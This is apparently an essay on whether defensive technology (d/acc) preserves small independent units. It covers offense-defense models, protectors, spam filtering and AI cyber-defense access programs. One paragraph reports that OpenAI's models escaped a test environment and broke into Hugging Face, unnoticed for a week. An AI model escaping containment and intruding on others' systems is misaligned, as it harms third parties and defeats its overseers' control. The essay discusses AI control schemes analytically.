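Setting up defensive technology may also take too much of a small unit's strength. Suppose a system takes 4 points of strength to set up, whatever the unit's size, and multiplies the remaining strength by 8. The unit of 5 has 1 left, defends with 8, and falls. The unit of 10 has 6 left and defends with 48, enough to stop the conqueror, which has grown to 45. If setup took 6 points instead, the unit of 10 would defend with 32 and fall too.

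A technology can thus favor defense for everyone who can afford it and still reduce the number of independent units. Castles had the opposite effect in Bean's account, giving small European rulers an advantage until siege artillery arrived. Buterin therefore has a good reason to prefer vaccines that local laboratories can make to missile shields. Free software is even easier for small units to afford, because one group can pay to write a secure program and a village can copy it for almost nothing. The village still needs someone who can install and maintain it.

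### Allies on both sides

Alliances can protect small units without any defensive advantage. At a multiplier of 1, the units of 25 and 20 can together hold off the largest, 45 to 40. If the largest recruits the unit of 10, it has 50, and the smallest unit, with 5, can even the sides by joining the defenders. The smallest unit can be worth protecting because its choice can decide whether the attackers are stronger, though it has only a twentieth of the world's strength.

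In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, the political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook asked when a balance of power or a system of collective security can preserve every state with nobody to enforce agreements. Where either can, defensive technology only partly explains why many states survive, because states also have an interest in stopping one another from making conquests.

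Attackers can form alliances too. A multiplier of 8 protects the unit of 5 from the largest unit acting alone, but the two largest together have 65 and would overcome it. To be safe from all the others at once, it would need a multiplier of 19. Better defenses help a defensive alliance by giving its members time to send help. But if help arrives too late, the allies have to attack the conqueror in its new position, where the multiplier now favors the conqueror.

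### When both sides spend more

So far this section has treated the multiplier as a fixed property of the technology, but it can change as the two sides invest more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and the political scientist Allan Dafoe point out that a common definition of this balance assumes that if 3 million dollars of attacking forces can just beat 1 million of defending forces, 6 million can just beat 2 million. There is no general reason for this to be true. A wall along half a border may achieve very little because the attacker can go around it, so completing the wall can far more than double the protection.

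Their invasion model divides a front into a number of points. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its forces evenly. The attacker concentrates as many troops as can usefully fight at one point, then fills a second point, and so on. In the version they plot, there are ten points, a breakthrough takes a local superiority of 2 to 1, and a force of 1 is the most that either side can use at any point. If the attacker's aim is to get a force of 1 through the line, their formula gives these requirements:

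| Defending force | Attacking force needed | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 2.2 |
| 5 | No force is large enough | Unlimited |

The first row makes the defender look stronger than it is, because an attacker would need a force of 1 even if the border were undefended. In the middle rows, a defending force of 2 loses to a smaller attacking force despite having a 2 to 1 advantage wherever the armies meet, because the attacker chooses where to fight. A defending force above 4.5 covers the front so thickly that no attacker can get enough of its force through.

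Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. As both sides invest more, the attacker benefits first by exploiting gaps, and the defender benefits later by closing them. They show that this can occur wherever a well-defended point is nearly safe and the defender can eventually cover every point. Their models are highly simplified, but a much more detailed model of land warfare by Stephen Biddle and colleagues predicts the same pattern.

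Small territories are at a disadvantage in the invasion model. If two countries have the same shape and one has a quarter of the other's land, its border is half as long. If it also has a quarter of the forces, it has half as many troops for each mile of border. In the model, the large country has the force of 5 it needs to cover its ten points completely. The small country needs 2.5 to cover its five points but has only 1.25. Only the large country has a secure front, even though both use the same weapons. Natural barriers can help the small country by reducing the number of places where an army can cross.

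Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of computer security uses similar arithmetic. A vulnerability in a program is useful to an attacker if the defenders haven't found it. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities and each side searches independently. If each side finds two, the attacker can expect to have 1.6 useful ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5, but if each finds all ten, the attacker has none. By their reasoning, tools that automate the search may help attackers at first and defenders later. New code could prevent the later shift toward defenders if it introduces vulnerabilities faster than defenders find them.

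A small software user does better than a small country defending its border. Garfinkel and Dafoe count everyone who wants a program patched as part of the defense, so a village clinic benefits when a large company finds and fixes a flaw in software they both use. The important point for d/acc is that the clinic gets the patch without paying to find the flaw.

Missile defense may never reach the point where more spending favors the defender. If each interceptor has an 80 percent chance of stopping its target, then on average two of ten missiles get past ten interceptors, and twenty of 100 get past 100, so more missiles get through as both sides expand equally. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a defender could fill the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think swarms of defensive drones might manage it, but are far from certain.

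### The price of a partial shift

A technology can change the multiplier by too little to make conquest unprofitable. Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Dafoe consider this case in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*. They argue that states do best when defense has a large advantage and second best when offense does, provided war isn't too costly. States do worst near the middle.

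The model has two identical states, each with the same resources every year. They decide how much to spend on arms, observe each other's choice, and then decide whether to attack. If there is peace, they face the same decisions the next year. If there is war, the loser disappears, and the winner takes over its territory and no longer needs an army. An attacker with arms x wins against a defender with arms y with probability

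mx / (mx + y).

The number m measures offensive advantage, so it is the inverse of the defender's multiplier. At m = 1/3, an attacker needs three times the defender's arms for an even chance of winning.

When defense has a large advantage, a small army is enough to deter an attack, and both states can spend nearly everything on other things. As the advantage shrinks, deterrence takes more arms, so welfare, measured by the resources left for other uses, steadily falls. Eventually, if war isn't ruinous, the states can't afford armies large enough to deter an attack, and war follows.

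Once war is certain, a further shift toward offense can improve matters for two reasons. First, additional arms become less useful. If two states are equally armed, a small increase in spending changes the attacker's chance of winning in proportion to m / (m + 1)², where m is the advantage of offense over defense. This is 0.25 when neither side has the advantage, but only 0.09 when either has an advantage of 9 to 1. With an advantage that large, who strikes first matters more than the size of the army. Second, wars end sooner. Bressler and colleagues assume that each military operation ends in stalemate with probability 1 / (m + 1), so the average war lasts two operations at m = 1 and 1.1 at m = 9.

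A large shift toward offense can therefore leave the two states better off in total than an armed peace would, even though one of them disappears. Bressler and colleagues cite the end of Japan's warring states period, when siege cannon helped a few rulers unify the country. They still prefer a voluntary federation, which would bring the savings without the war.

This measure of welfare gives no weight to plurality. When one state absorbs the other, the model counts the end of military spending as a gain but doesn't count the loss of an independent government. Bressler and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out personal liberty, the benefits of political competition and the danger of a bad regime entrenching itself. They also leave out alliances. The version posted in October 2024 had not gone through peer review.

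For someone who values independent states, the result mainly shows how far a defensive shift has to go. Suppose offense starts with a 9 to 1 advantage and new defenses eliminate it. The weaker side in a war then has a better chance of holding out, but states have more reason to arm heavily, and wars last longer. Only a further shift, to the point where a modest army reliably deters attack, allows both peace and independence with little military spending. If offense and defense start out evenly balanced, however, any shift toward defense is an improvement in the model.

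The warning applies less well outside war between states. Strong offense looks tolerable in the model because a decisive conquest can end a rivalry. A successful computer crime doesn't put an end to others, and an epidemic that infects everyone quickly brings no comparable benefit. An air filter that removes half the virus in a room is useful even if a complete defense is years away. Most of the technologies Buterin favors are of this kind.

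Conquest can also become unattractive without any change in the offense-defense balance. If the losses from winning would exceed the value of the prize even against an undefended opponent, neither state attacks, however strong offense is. Small units protected in this way stay independent because war is so destructive. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and think it may hold today for many countries with nuclear weapons or nuclear-armed protectors. They warn that their model omits accidental nuclear war and the danger to a country that is still building its first weapons.

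The five units show that a partial shift toward defense can still leave small states unable to keep their independence. At a multiplier of 1, the largest unit needs a strength of just over 25 to overcome its strongest neighbor. At 2.7 it needs more than 67.5, so the fighting would probably be much bloodier. But by the time it attacks this neighbor, it has absorbed the other three units and has a strength of 75, so the neighbor still loses its independence.

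## Whether better defenses reduce the need for a central protector

Power can become centralized without conquest, because frightened people hand it to a protector. Premise 3 is that people who can protect themselves cheaply need a central protector less and give one less power. This is Buterin's second argument, and it applies even to people who will never be invaded by a foreign army.

### What frightened people will pay

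Where attack is easy, Buterin expects somebody to offer protection and then stay in power permanently. Cheap self-defense could prevent this. Suppose attacks cost a village 30 a year, and a protector's guards would reduce the losses to 10. The village gains by accepting him if the taxes and obedience he demands are worth less than 20 a year to it. If the villagers can instead buy locks for 2 a year that reduce the losses to 12, their total cost without a protector is 14, so the guards are worth at most 4. The locks protect the village slightly less well than the guards would, but they reduce the most a protector can demand by four-fifths.

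This calculation holds only if the village can still refuse a protector. Once he has tax collectors and armed men, he can stay on after locks become cheap. So defensive technology should be better at preventing protectors from arising than at removing them. It also has to arrive before people are desperate, which is a good reason for the acceleration in d/acc.

Buterin applies the same reasoning to the police and health authorities, using secure software and fast vaccines as examples. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first vaccine to complete large trials that December. In the months between, many governments ordered people to stay home. Buterin wants it to take a month to go from detecting an outbreak to distributing a vaccine. He would like the vaccine to be a nasal spray that people can take without going to a clinic.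 If governments restrict gatherings only until a vaccine arrives, a faster vaccine shortens the restrictions.

But the vaccine also gave governments something new to compel. A vaccine that slows transmission protects the neighbors of the person who takes it, so a government may want more people to take it than would volunteer. Buterin himself complains in *d/acc* that vaccine mandates and compulsory distancing produced a backlash that may last for decades. Air filters protect everyone in the room, even people who ignore them, so a government has no need to compel each person. But the building's owner still has to install them, and a government might compel the owner.

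Software has a similar limit. Secure phones leave the police fewer thefts to investigate, but somebody must keep the phones secure, and users who ignore updates can endanger others. Buterin accepts that defensive technology can't replace punishment everywhere. For instance, he doesn't want everyone to have to wear body armor. Armor would burden everyone every day, while laws against shooting people burden mainly those who want to shoot.

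### Bostrom's answer to the same danger

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also worries about a world where attack is easy, but in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) he proposes surveillance as the response. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly beneficial or mixed balls. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His best-known example is a hypothetical world where physics allows anyone to set off a nuclear explosion with simple materials.

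Bostrom argues that civilization would probably not survive such a discovery in its present condition. States can't reliably stop individuals from doing what nearly everyone condemns, no authority can make all states cooperate, and human motives vary enough that somebody would use the weapon. The remedies he examines include far more effective preventive policing and global governance. He illustrates the policing with a thought experiment about a "freedom tag" worn by everyone, which would continuously upload video and audio for machines to interpret. He recognizes that a despot could use the same apparatus. *d/acc* quotes the scenario as an example of extreme centralized control.

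Bostrom's argument depends on weapons so destructive that even a few successful attacks would be catastrophic. If one person in ten million would use such a weapon, a world of 8 billion contains 800 such people, and a defense that stops 99 percent of their attempts lets eight succeed. Surveillance also has to be nearly perfect, because police who catch 99 percent of the 800 still miss eight. But surveillance can work against weapons for which nobody has invented a defense.

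Diseases support Buterin's argument better, because many imperfect defenses can add up to a nearly complete one. Suppose each patient would infect three others, and filters, masks and tests prevent 70 percent of those infections. Each patient then infects 0.9 others on average, and one initial case leads to about 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10 cases in total before the outbreak ends. But if each patient would infect ten others, the same defenses still let each patient infect three on average, and the epidemic grows. An attacker could also start many outbreaks at once by releasing the virus in many cities.

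Defensive technology can therefore replace surveillance against some threats that worry Bostrom, but not against the cheap nuclear bomb. Bostrom also favors developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, so he and Buterin disagree mainly about what to do when protection isn't available. Buterin's best objection to surveillance is that nobody watches the people who run it. He thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects governments to exempt their own militaries from safety rules. Putting a freedom tag on every citizen would do little to stop officially approved work on dangerous viruses in a government laboratory.

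### How spam defense concentrated email

Premise 3 also assumes that people can get the defense without depending on whoever supplies it. A medieval castle protected villagers who sheltered inside, but the lord controlled the gate, which may be why Buterin rejects castles as a model. In 2023 he gave a counterexample to his own hopes, observing that the need to block spam had put email largely in the hands of a few companies and that it had become very hard to run your own mail server or start a new provider.

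Email is an open standard, so anyone can set up a server that exchanges messages with all the others. But sending a message costs almost nothing, so spammers send millions. Spam filters improve with the amount of mail they process. If a spammer writes to one address in a thousand, a provider with 100 million mailboxes receives about 100,000 copies and can quickly recognize the pattern. A server with fifty mailboxes will probably receive none, and if one does arrive, the server has no other copies to compare it with.

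Large email providers also judge a message partly by the reputation of the server that sent it. A new server has no reputation, so its legitimate mail may go to the spam folder. A village that runs its own server therefore needs the approval of a few companies whose customers it wants to reach. This happens without anyone forbidding small servers. The filters protect people, but they also concentrate power because they work better on a large scale.

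Buterin also suggests using blockchains to make spam expensive even when senders are anonymous. Suppose a spammer earns one dollar for every 10,000 messages, or a hundredth of a cent each. If each message required a deposit of a tenth of a cent, which the sender lost if the recipient reported it as spam, the campaign could cost ten times what it earned. Honest senders would get their deposits back, and the smallest server could demand the same deposit as the largest. But everyone would have to agree on a payment system, and spammers who took over other people's accounts would be risking other people's money. Most users also had little reason to switch when large providers already filtered their mail for free.

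Protection against scams also tends to rely on a central protector. Buterin considers info defense more collective than cyber defense, because it takes a large and knowledgeable group to work out what is true or which investment is a fraud. MetaMask, a program for holding cryptocurrency, keeps a database of scam sites and automatically blocks them. This helps users who can't recognize a scam, but whoever maintains the database can also block an honest business, by mistake or on purpose. An appeals process or a choice of competing databases would reduce this power but be less convenient.

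### The chips that need three signatures

Buterin himself outlines a form of central control in which industrial AI chips would stop working without weekly signatures from three international bodies. At least one of the bodies would have no military ties. One set of signatures would cover every device, so the bodies could not disable one country's chips while leaving another's running. He hopes this would also prevent exemptions for armies. The scheme would exclude consumer computers, and he expects the nuisance of going online each week to discourage anyone from extending it to them.

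All three bodies have to sign, so any one of them can stop the world's industrial AI. Suppose each has a 1 percent chance of failing to sign in a given week because of a dispute, a mistake or a break-in, and these failures are independent. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 79 percent. If two signatures were enough, the chance would fall to about 1.5 percent, but then two careless or captured bodies could keep the chips running during an emergency. Requiring all three signatures suits Buterin's purpose of making AI easy to stop, but it also lets each body bargain by threatening to withhold its signature.

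The all-or-nothing design makes the threat harder to abuse. A body that withheld its signature to punish one country would also stop its own supporters' data centers. That is an improvement on export controls, which one government can aim at another. Still, a hospital that depended on the chips would have no vote on the decision and no other supplier.

Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap, because a laptop can probably do in five years what a supercomputer can do today. By then the bodies would have to give up their control or extend it to laptops. He argues for using the time gained to build other defenses quickly, and suggests making computer owners legally liable if an AI takes over their machines and uses them to cause catastrophic harm. Courts would have to enforce this, but owners could choose their own protection. A small firm might then buy protection from the largest security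 company to satisfy its insurer, which would recreate the problem seen with email.

### Who controls five kinds of defense

Different people or organizations can control different parts of a defense. For example, a government may pay for a vaccine that a private company makes, and a user can operate a phone whose security chip she cannot inspect. The table describes open-source encryption, air filters and vaccines in their usual form, along with national missile defense and the most capable AI systems for finding software flaws.

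| Defense | Who pays | Who operates it | Who can switch it off | Who can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Donors, volunteers and firms | Each user | The user; a government can ban it but may struggle to enforce the ban | Anyone who can read the code |
| Air filtration | The building's owner | The building's owner | The building's owner | Anyone with an air-quality meter |
| Vaccines | Governments, insurers and donors | Clinics, with doses from a few manufacturers | Manufacturers and regulators can stop new doses | Regulators, or any capable laboratory if the recipe is open |
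| Missile defense | Taxpayers | The armed forces | The government, or a foreign supplier of interceptors | The armed forces and the manufacturer |
| AI vulnerability-finding | Customers, partly with the developer's credits | The developer runs the model and approved customers direct it | The developer, or a government that can give it orders | The developer and the testers it admits |

Encryption and air filtration fit premise 3 best, because small groups can run them without anyone's continuing permission. Missile defense fits it worst, because a village can't buy its own share of a national system, and people monitoring the whole sky must decide within minutes whether to fire. Vaccines fit it better if their makers publish the recipe and ordinary laboratories can follow it.

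It also matters whether a defense keeps working after its supplier leaves. A manufacturer cannot take back immunity from someone who has already been vaccinated, and a software patch stays installed after its programmer stops working on it. But a missile battery needs more interceptors, and a satellite network needs an operator. Buterin praises Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, for keeping Ukraine connected during the war. Yet Musk said in 2023 that he had refused a Ukrainian request to activate it around Sevastopol, in Crimea, for an attack on the Russian fleet. Ukraine's network could survive damage on the ground, but Musk could decide from abroad where it worked.

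Open defenses are hard to fund, partly because a company earns less from something that everyone can copy. Buterin concedes in *d/acc* that avoiding central control interferes with many ordinary business models, and that private companies own the leading projects in most of the fields he cares about. Schemes that let many small donors direct the money have rewarded popularity and neglected the obscure software that other software depends on. Letting a smaller group of experts decide reduces this problem but favors people who know the experts.

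In deep funding, Buterin's newest idea, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the answers to the questions the jurors didn't consider, and the scheme favors the models that agree best with the jurors' answers. This would spread out the decision about who deserves funding, but someone must still provide the money. Balvi, a fund Buterin helped start with a windfall of cryptocurrency, pays for defenses against airborne disease and requires its projects to be open source. A rich donor is also a center of power, but has much less control once the designs are public.

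### Who got the best AI for cyber defense in 2026

AI systems that find security flaws should be a good case for d/acc, since they could give a small organization the skills of an expensive security team. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, decided that its newest system, Claude Mythos Preview, was too dangerous for general release. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the system had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

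Anthropic gave the model to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens (a token is a short word or part of one).

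In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations from more than fifteen countries to Project Glasswing. Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that a successful attack on these organizations' software could be catastrophic, and that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. It had given access to only about 200, but many of them make software that millions of others use.

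Anthropic then split the line into Fable models for the public, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, and Mythos models for organizations it has vetted. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists that later model at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68 percent less than the Preview. Security teams apply through a verification program, which has had three levels of access since October. By default, Anthropic keeps customers' data for thirty days to look for misuse. That data could also reveal flaws that customers have found but not yet fixed, which would make it valuable to a thief. Anthropic is working on a system that would leave the data with the customer and still monitor it automatically.

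OpenAI's program, Daybreak, also admits individuals. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels, Blue and Red. Blue supports everyday defensive work such as reviewing code and responding to break-ins. Red gives access to models OpenAI has trained for work closer to an attack, such as turning a flaw into a working exploit to prove that it is dangerous. Applicants must verify their identity, accept monitoring and limits on use, and make legal declarations about their work. Since September, individual users have also needed a physical security key.

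OpenAI measured how often its models carried out advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol, its general model, completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2 percent for users with Blue approval, while the specialized GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95 percent for users with Red approval. Blue approval makes almost no difference for this kind of work, so defenders who do it need Red approval.

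OpenAI was more cautious again with GPT-6 Astra. Fortune (2026) reports that in September OpenAI gave the model first to a small group it declined to name, and planned to extend access through Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the released version could review code for weaknesses but blocked advanced work such as creating exploits. OpenAI promised to let trusted Daybreak users do more later. In November it offered a limited number of Red customers a specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it says beats Astra at most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse.

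### The developers' case for restricting access

The developers' main argument is that defenders who want to fix a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it use the same skill to find it. In June Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, no AI developer had safeguards good enough to release Mythos-level abilities to everyone. It expected many other AI companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, possibly without protection against misuse. Restricting access in the meantime gives defenders a chance to fix important software before attackers have equally good tools.

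The value of this head start depends on how much software the approved defenders maintain and how many of its flaws they fix. Suppose they maintain 60 percent of the software that people depend on and fix half of the flaws that the model can find there. When attackers get an equally good model, 70 percent of the flaws it can find across all of that software are still open. If the defenders fix nine-tenths of the flaws in the software they maintain, 46 percent are still open, most of them in software that no approved defender maintains. Releasing the model to everyone at once would leave all of the flaws open at the start, so the restriction does help, even for people who install the patches without ever hearing of the program.

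Repair has turned out to be slow. Anthropic reported that its first fifty or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and that checking, reporting and patching them had become the bottleneck. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports that experts using OpenAI's models to help the maintainers of open-source software identified 1,885 issues and produced 661 patches, of which maintainers had accepted 458. Some of the issues may be duplicates or false alarms, but the figures suggest that giving more people the model would achieve more if they also got help with repairs.

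To provide some of that help, OpenAI has committed 1 billion dollars in subsidized access over six months to water systems, community banks, local governments, open-source maintainers and other defenders with little money. The money is credit for OpenAI's own products, and the offer starts in the United States, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. This may be the only such protection a small water utility can afford, but it is also a good way for OpenAI to acquire customers who will find it hard to leave.

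### The cost of depending on two companies

The restrictions keep out some defenders as well as attackers. OpenAI admitted that its limits on Astra would prevent some legitimate work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). Defenders without access can download the same models, so the restrictions do not leave them weaker than these attackers, but they lose the lead that restricted access was supposed to give them.

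Choosing who gets that lead is a form of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organizations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A security company that gets the best model before its competitors has an advantage in selling services, whatever the developer intended. Governments get access more easily, at least in the United States. OpenAI approves every verified federal, state, local or tribal government entity for Blue and charges it half price, while a nonprofit that asks for subsidized access may not get it.

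Governments can also override developers' decisions about who gets access. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had no way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter cited national security but gave no details. The company believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, but it had examined the evidence and found only minor flaws that other public models could also find.

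About two weeks later, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to around 100 American organizations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered the government more early access. Anthropic agrees that a government should be able to block dangerous releases, but wants a clear legal process for it. Even if that process were fair, a foreign water company that relied on Mythos 5 would have no vote in Washington's decision. The company would have lost its best defense, though it could still have used Anthropic's other models.

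Suppliers of defense can also be a source of attacks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and code. Fortune reports that OpenAI did not know for a week. OpenAI then paused new training for two weeks and added more monitoring of its agents. The incident supports Buterin's warning that the center itself may be dangerous. It also supports OpenAI's view that such systems need careful control, because thousands of less careful operators might take longer than a week to notice a similar escape.

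Neither company is a protector in Buterin's full sense, because they have no police, they compete with each other, and customers can stop paying them. Their power over defenders depends on how far their models stay ahead of the ones anyone can download. The longer the lead, the longer restricting access keeps dangerous abilities from most attackers, but the more defenders need the companies' approval to protect themselves well.

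The patches are the most decentralized part of the arrangement. A village clinic can install them without applying to anyone, and neither Anthropic nor the US government can take them back. But the clinic may also have a booking system that a local programmer wrote years ago. No large company has a reason to search that program for flaws, so the clinic needs its own access to a model that can find them, or a downloadable model good enough to do so.

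## What mountains, seas and steppes show

Buterin's main evidence that easy defense helps freedom comes from geography. Mountains and seas have hindered invaders for centuries, long enough for institutions to develop behind them, so we can compare the societies they sheltered with societies on open ground. The comparison tests whether societies that are hard to conquer stay independent, and whether safe societies then disperse power and leave people freer. It supports the claim about independence much better than the claim about freedom.

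### The Swiss cantons and their subjects

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin presents Switzerland as close to a classical-liberal utopia. Its provinces, the cantons, hold much of the power, voters decide major questions in referendums, and many residents don't know who the president is. He credits both good political strategy and the mountains for the country's survival. Others in the movement also cite Switzerland. At an Ethereum conference, Munro and Wang's *d/acc social tech from a swiss perspective* (2024) proposed building on 700 years of decentralized Swiss governance.

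The confederation is indeed about 700 years old, counting from its traditional founding date of 1291, when Uri, Schwyz and Unterwalden formed an alliance. The terrain helped it survive. At Morgarten in 1315, the Swiss trapped a Habsburg army between a steep slope and a lake and destroyed it. In the mountain cantons, male citizens met outdoors in an assembly called the Landsgemeinde to elect officials and vote on laws. These small, well-protected communities governed themselves, as Buterin's claim predicts.

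But the Swiss also won where the mountains gave them no help, so their independence owed something to their skill in attack. At Murten in 1476, they stormed the fortified camp of Charles the Bold, Duke of Burgundy, with dense formations of pikemen.

They also used that skill to take land. The confederates conquered the Aargau in 1415 and Thurgau in 1460, and by the early sixteenth century they held most of what is now Ticino. Groups of cantons ruled many of these territories jointly and took turns appointing the governor. Bern took Vaud from the Duke of Savoy in 1536 and kept it for 262 years. People in the conquered territories often kept their local customs and courts but had no vote in the governments that ruled them.

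The Leventina, an Alpine valley south of the Gotthard Pass, belonged to Uri, which had one of the most participatory governments in Europe. When the valley revolted in 1755, Uri sent troops, who made the inhabitants kneel while an executioner beheaded three of the leaders. Both places were mountainous, so terrain can't explain why men in Uri chose their rulers and men in the Leventina did not. Uri's soldiers came from the next valley and knew the pass, so the mountains didn't stop them.

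The alliance that kept foreign princes out also helped the cantons control their own people. In an agreement at Stans in 1481, they promised to help one another against rebellious subjects. In 1653, peasants around Lucerne, Bern, Solothurn and Basel rose against the city governments, which defeated them with help from other cantons.

The subject territories gained their freedom only when the country's defenses failed. In 1798 a French army invaded, and the new Helvetic Republic declared all citizens equal. The French also plundered Bern's treasury and killed hundreds of people in Nidwalden, a mountain district that refused the new constitution. When Napoleon restored the cantons in 1803, he made Aargau, Thurgau, Ticino and Vaud cantons equal to the old ones. So for nearly 400 of the 700 years, Swiss decentralization meant that some communities governed themselves while many more lived under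 governors sent by others.

Mountains did not produce self-government elsewhere in the Alps either. The dukes of Savoy held both sides of the western range and governed without a parliament from the 1560s. Even in modern Switzerland, local self-rule has sometimes restricted people's rights. Appenzell Innerrhoden, a small canton in the foothills that still has a Landsgemeinde, refused women the vote in cantonal affairs until the federal supreme court overruled it in 1990.

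Germany never invaded Switzerland in the Second World War, which is stronger evidence that mountains protect defenders, though it again concerns independence. The Swiss army planned to retreat to an Alpine stronghold, the *réduit national*. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how hard such terrain is to attack with the twelve battles that Italy and Austria-Hungary fought along the Isonzo river in the First World War. But the Swiss retreat would have abandoned the lowlands, where most of the population lived. Germany also gained from Swiss trade and from the railway tunnels to Italy, which the Swiss could have blown up. It is hard to say how much the terrain, the trade and the tunnels each deterred Hitler.

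### Zomia and the freedom to leave

Zomia fits the claim better than Switzerland if the outcome is personal independence. The historian Willem van Schendel coined the name in 2002 for a highland region of Asia. In *The Art of Not Being Governed* (2009), the political scientist James C. Scott uses it for the hills from Vietnam to northeastern India, including much of southwestern China. He estimates that the region covers about 2.5 million square kilometers and has about 100 million people.

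Scott argues that many of the hill peoples descended from people who had left a state, though people in the valleys often regarded them as primitive remnants who had never learned to live in one. The valley kingdoms depended on wet rice, which kept farmers and grain close together where officials could count and tax them. Those who wanted to escape taxes, forced labor, conscription, slavery or epidemics could move uphill. Steep paths made pursuit slow and expensive, an effect Scott calls the friction of terrain.

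Scott thinks the hill peoples' way of life also made them hard to govern. Many practiced shifting cultivation, in which farmers clear a plot, use it for a few years and move on. Cassava suited this well once it arrived from the Americas, because it could stay in the ground for up to two years. It was harder for a tax collector to seize than grain in a granary, since he had to find it and dig it up. Scott also suggests that some peoples gave up writing, which left them freer to change the stories of who they were and whom they owed obedience.

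This is a different kind of defense from a Swiss army at a mountain pass. Suppose a valley village would yield 10 a year in taxes and a hill village 2, while a garrison costs 3 in either. The king governs the valley village and leaves the hill village alone, even if neither would resist. The hill village is independent because it is poor and its wealth is hard to find. This kind of independence falls short of what Buterin wants, which is for people to be both safe and prosperous.

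The historian Victor Lieberman doubts that flight from the state explains as much as Scott thinks. In *A Zone of Refuge in Southeast Asia?* (2010), he accepts that hill peoples shaped their own societies but finds the documentary evidence for Scott's account weak, particularly because Scott didn't use Burmese-language sources. He also thinks Scott overestimates how much military success depended on controlling manpower. Maritime trade gave rulers revenue and weapons, so they had reasons to expand that had little to do with catching runaways.

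Lieberman's best evidence comes from Borneo. People in the island's interior also practiced shifting cultivation and spoke many local languages, but they had no powerful lowland state to escape. If the same customs developed without a predatory state nearby, soil, forest and distance may explain much of what Scott attributes to political choice. Some people in Zomia may still have fled a state, but one can't infer that from their customs alone.

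Some hill people also held power over others. In *Political Systems of Highland Burma* (1954), the anthropologist Edmund Leach described Kachin communities that moved between an egalitarian order and rule by hereditary chiefs. Scott himself reports that some hill groups raided others for slaves to sell in the valleys. Zomia is therefore evidence of plurality between political units and of personal independence for those who could get away, but the evidence on how equally communities shared power internally is mixed.

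Scott limits his argument to the period before about 1950. After that, roads, railways, telephones, aircraft and helicopters, which he calls "distance-demolishing technologies", helped states reach the hills. Governments could cross the mountains much more easily, so terrain alone no longer gave people the same protection.

### Horsemen and islands

Buterin takes his contrast between continental and maritime powers from Sarah Paine, a historian of naval and military strategy. A continental power has neighbors that can invade by land, so it tends to keep a large army, weaken those neighbors and seek territory as a buffer. A maritime power has the sea for protection and can grow rich by trading, so it benefits when other countries are prosperous and trade rules are secure.

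The steppe supports Buterin's account of conquest well. Horsemen could cross it quickly, and Genghis Khan's armies moved from one victory to the next. But this period was unusual even for the Mongols. According to Findlay, they were normally a loose tribal confederacy that lived off richer, settled neighbors. Herders could also move their wealth away from a bad chief, which rice farmers could not do.

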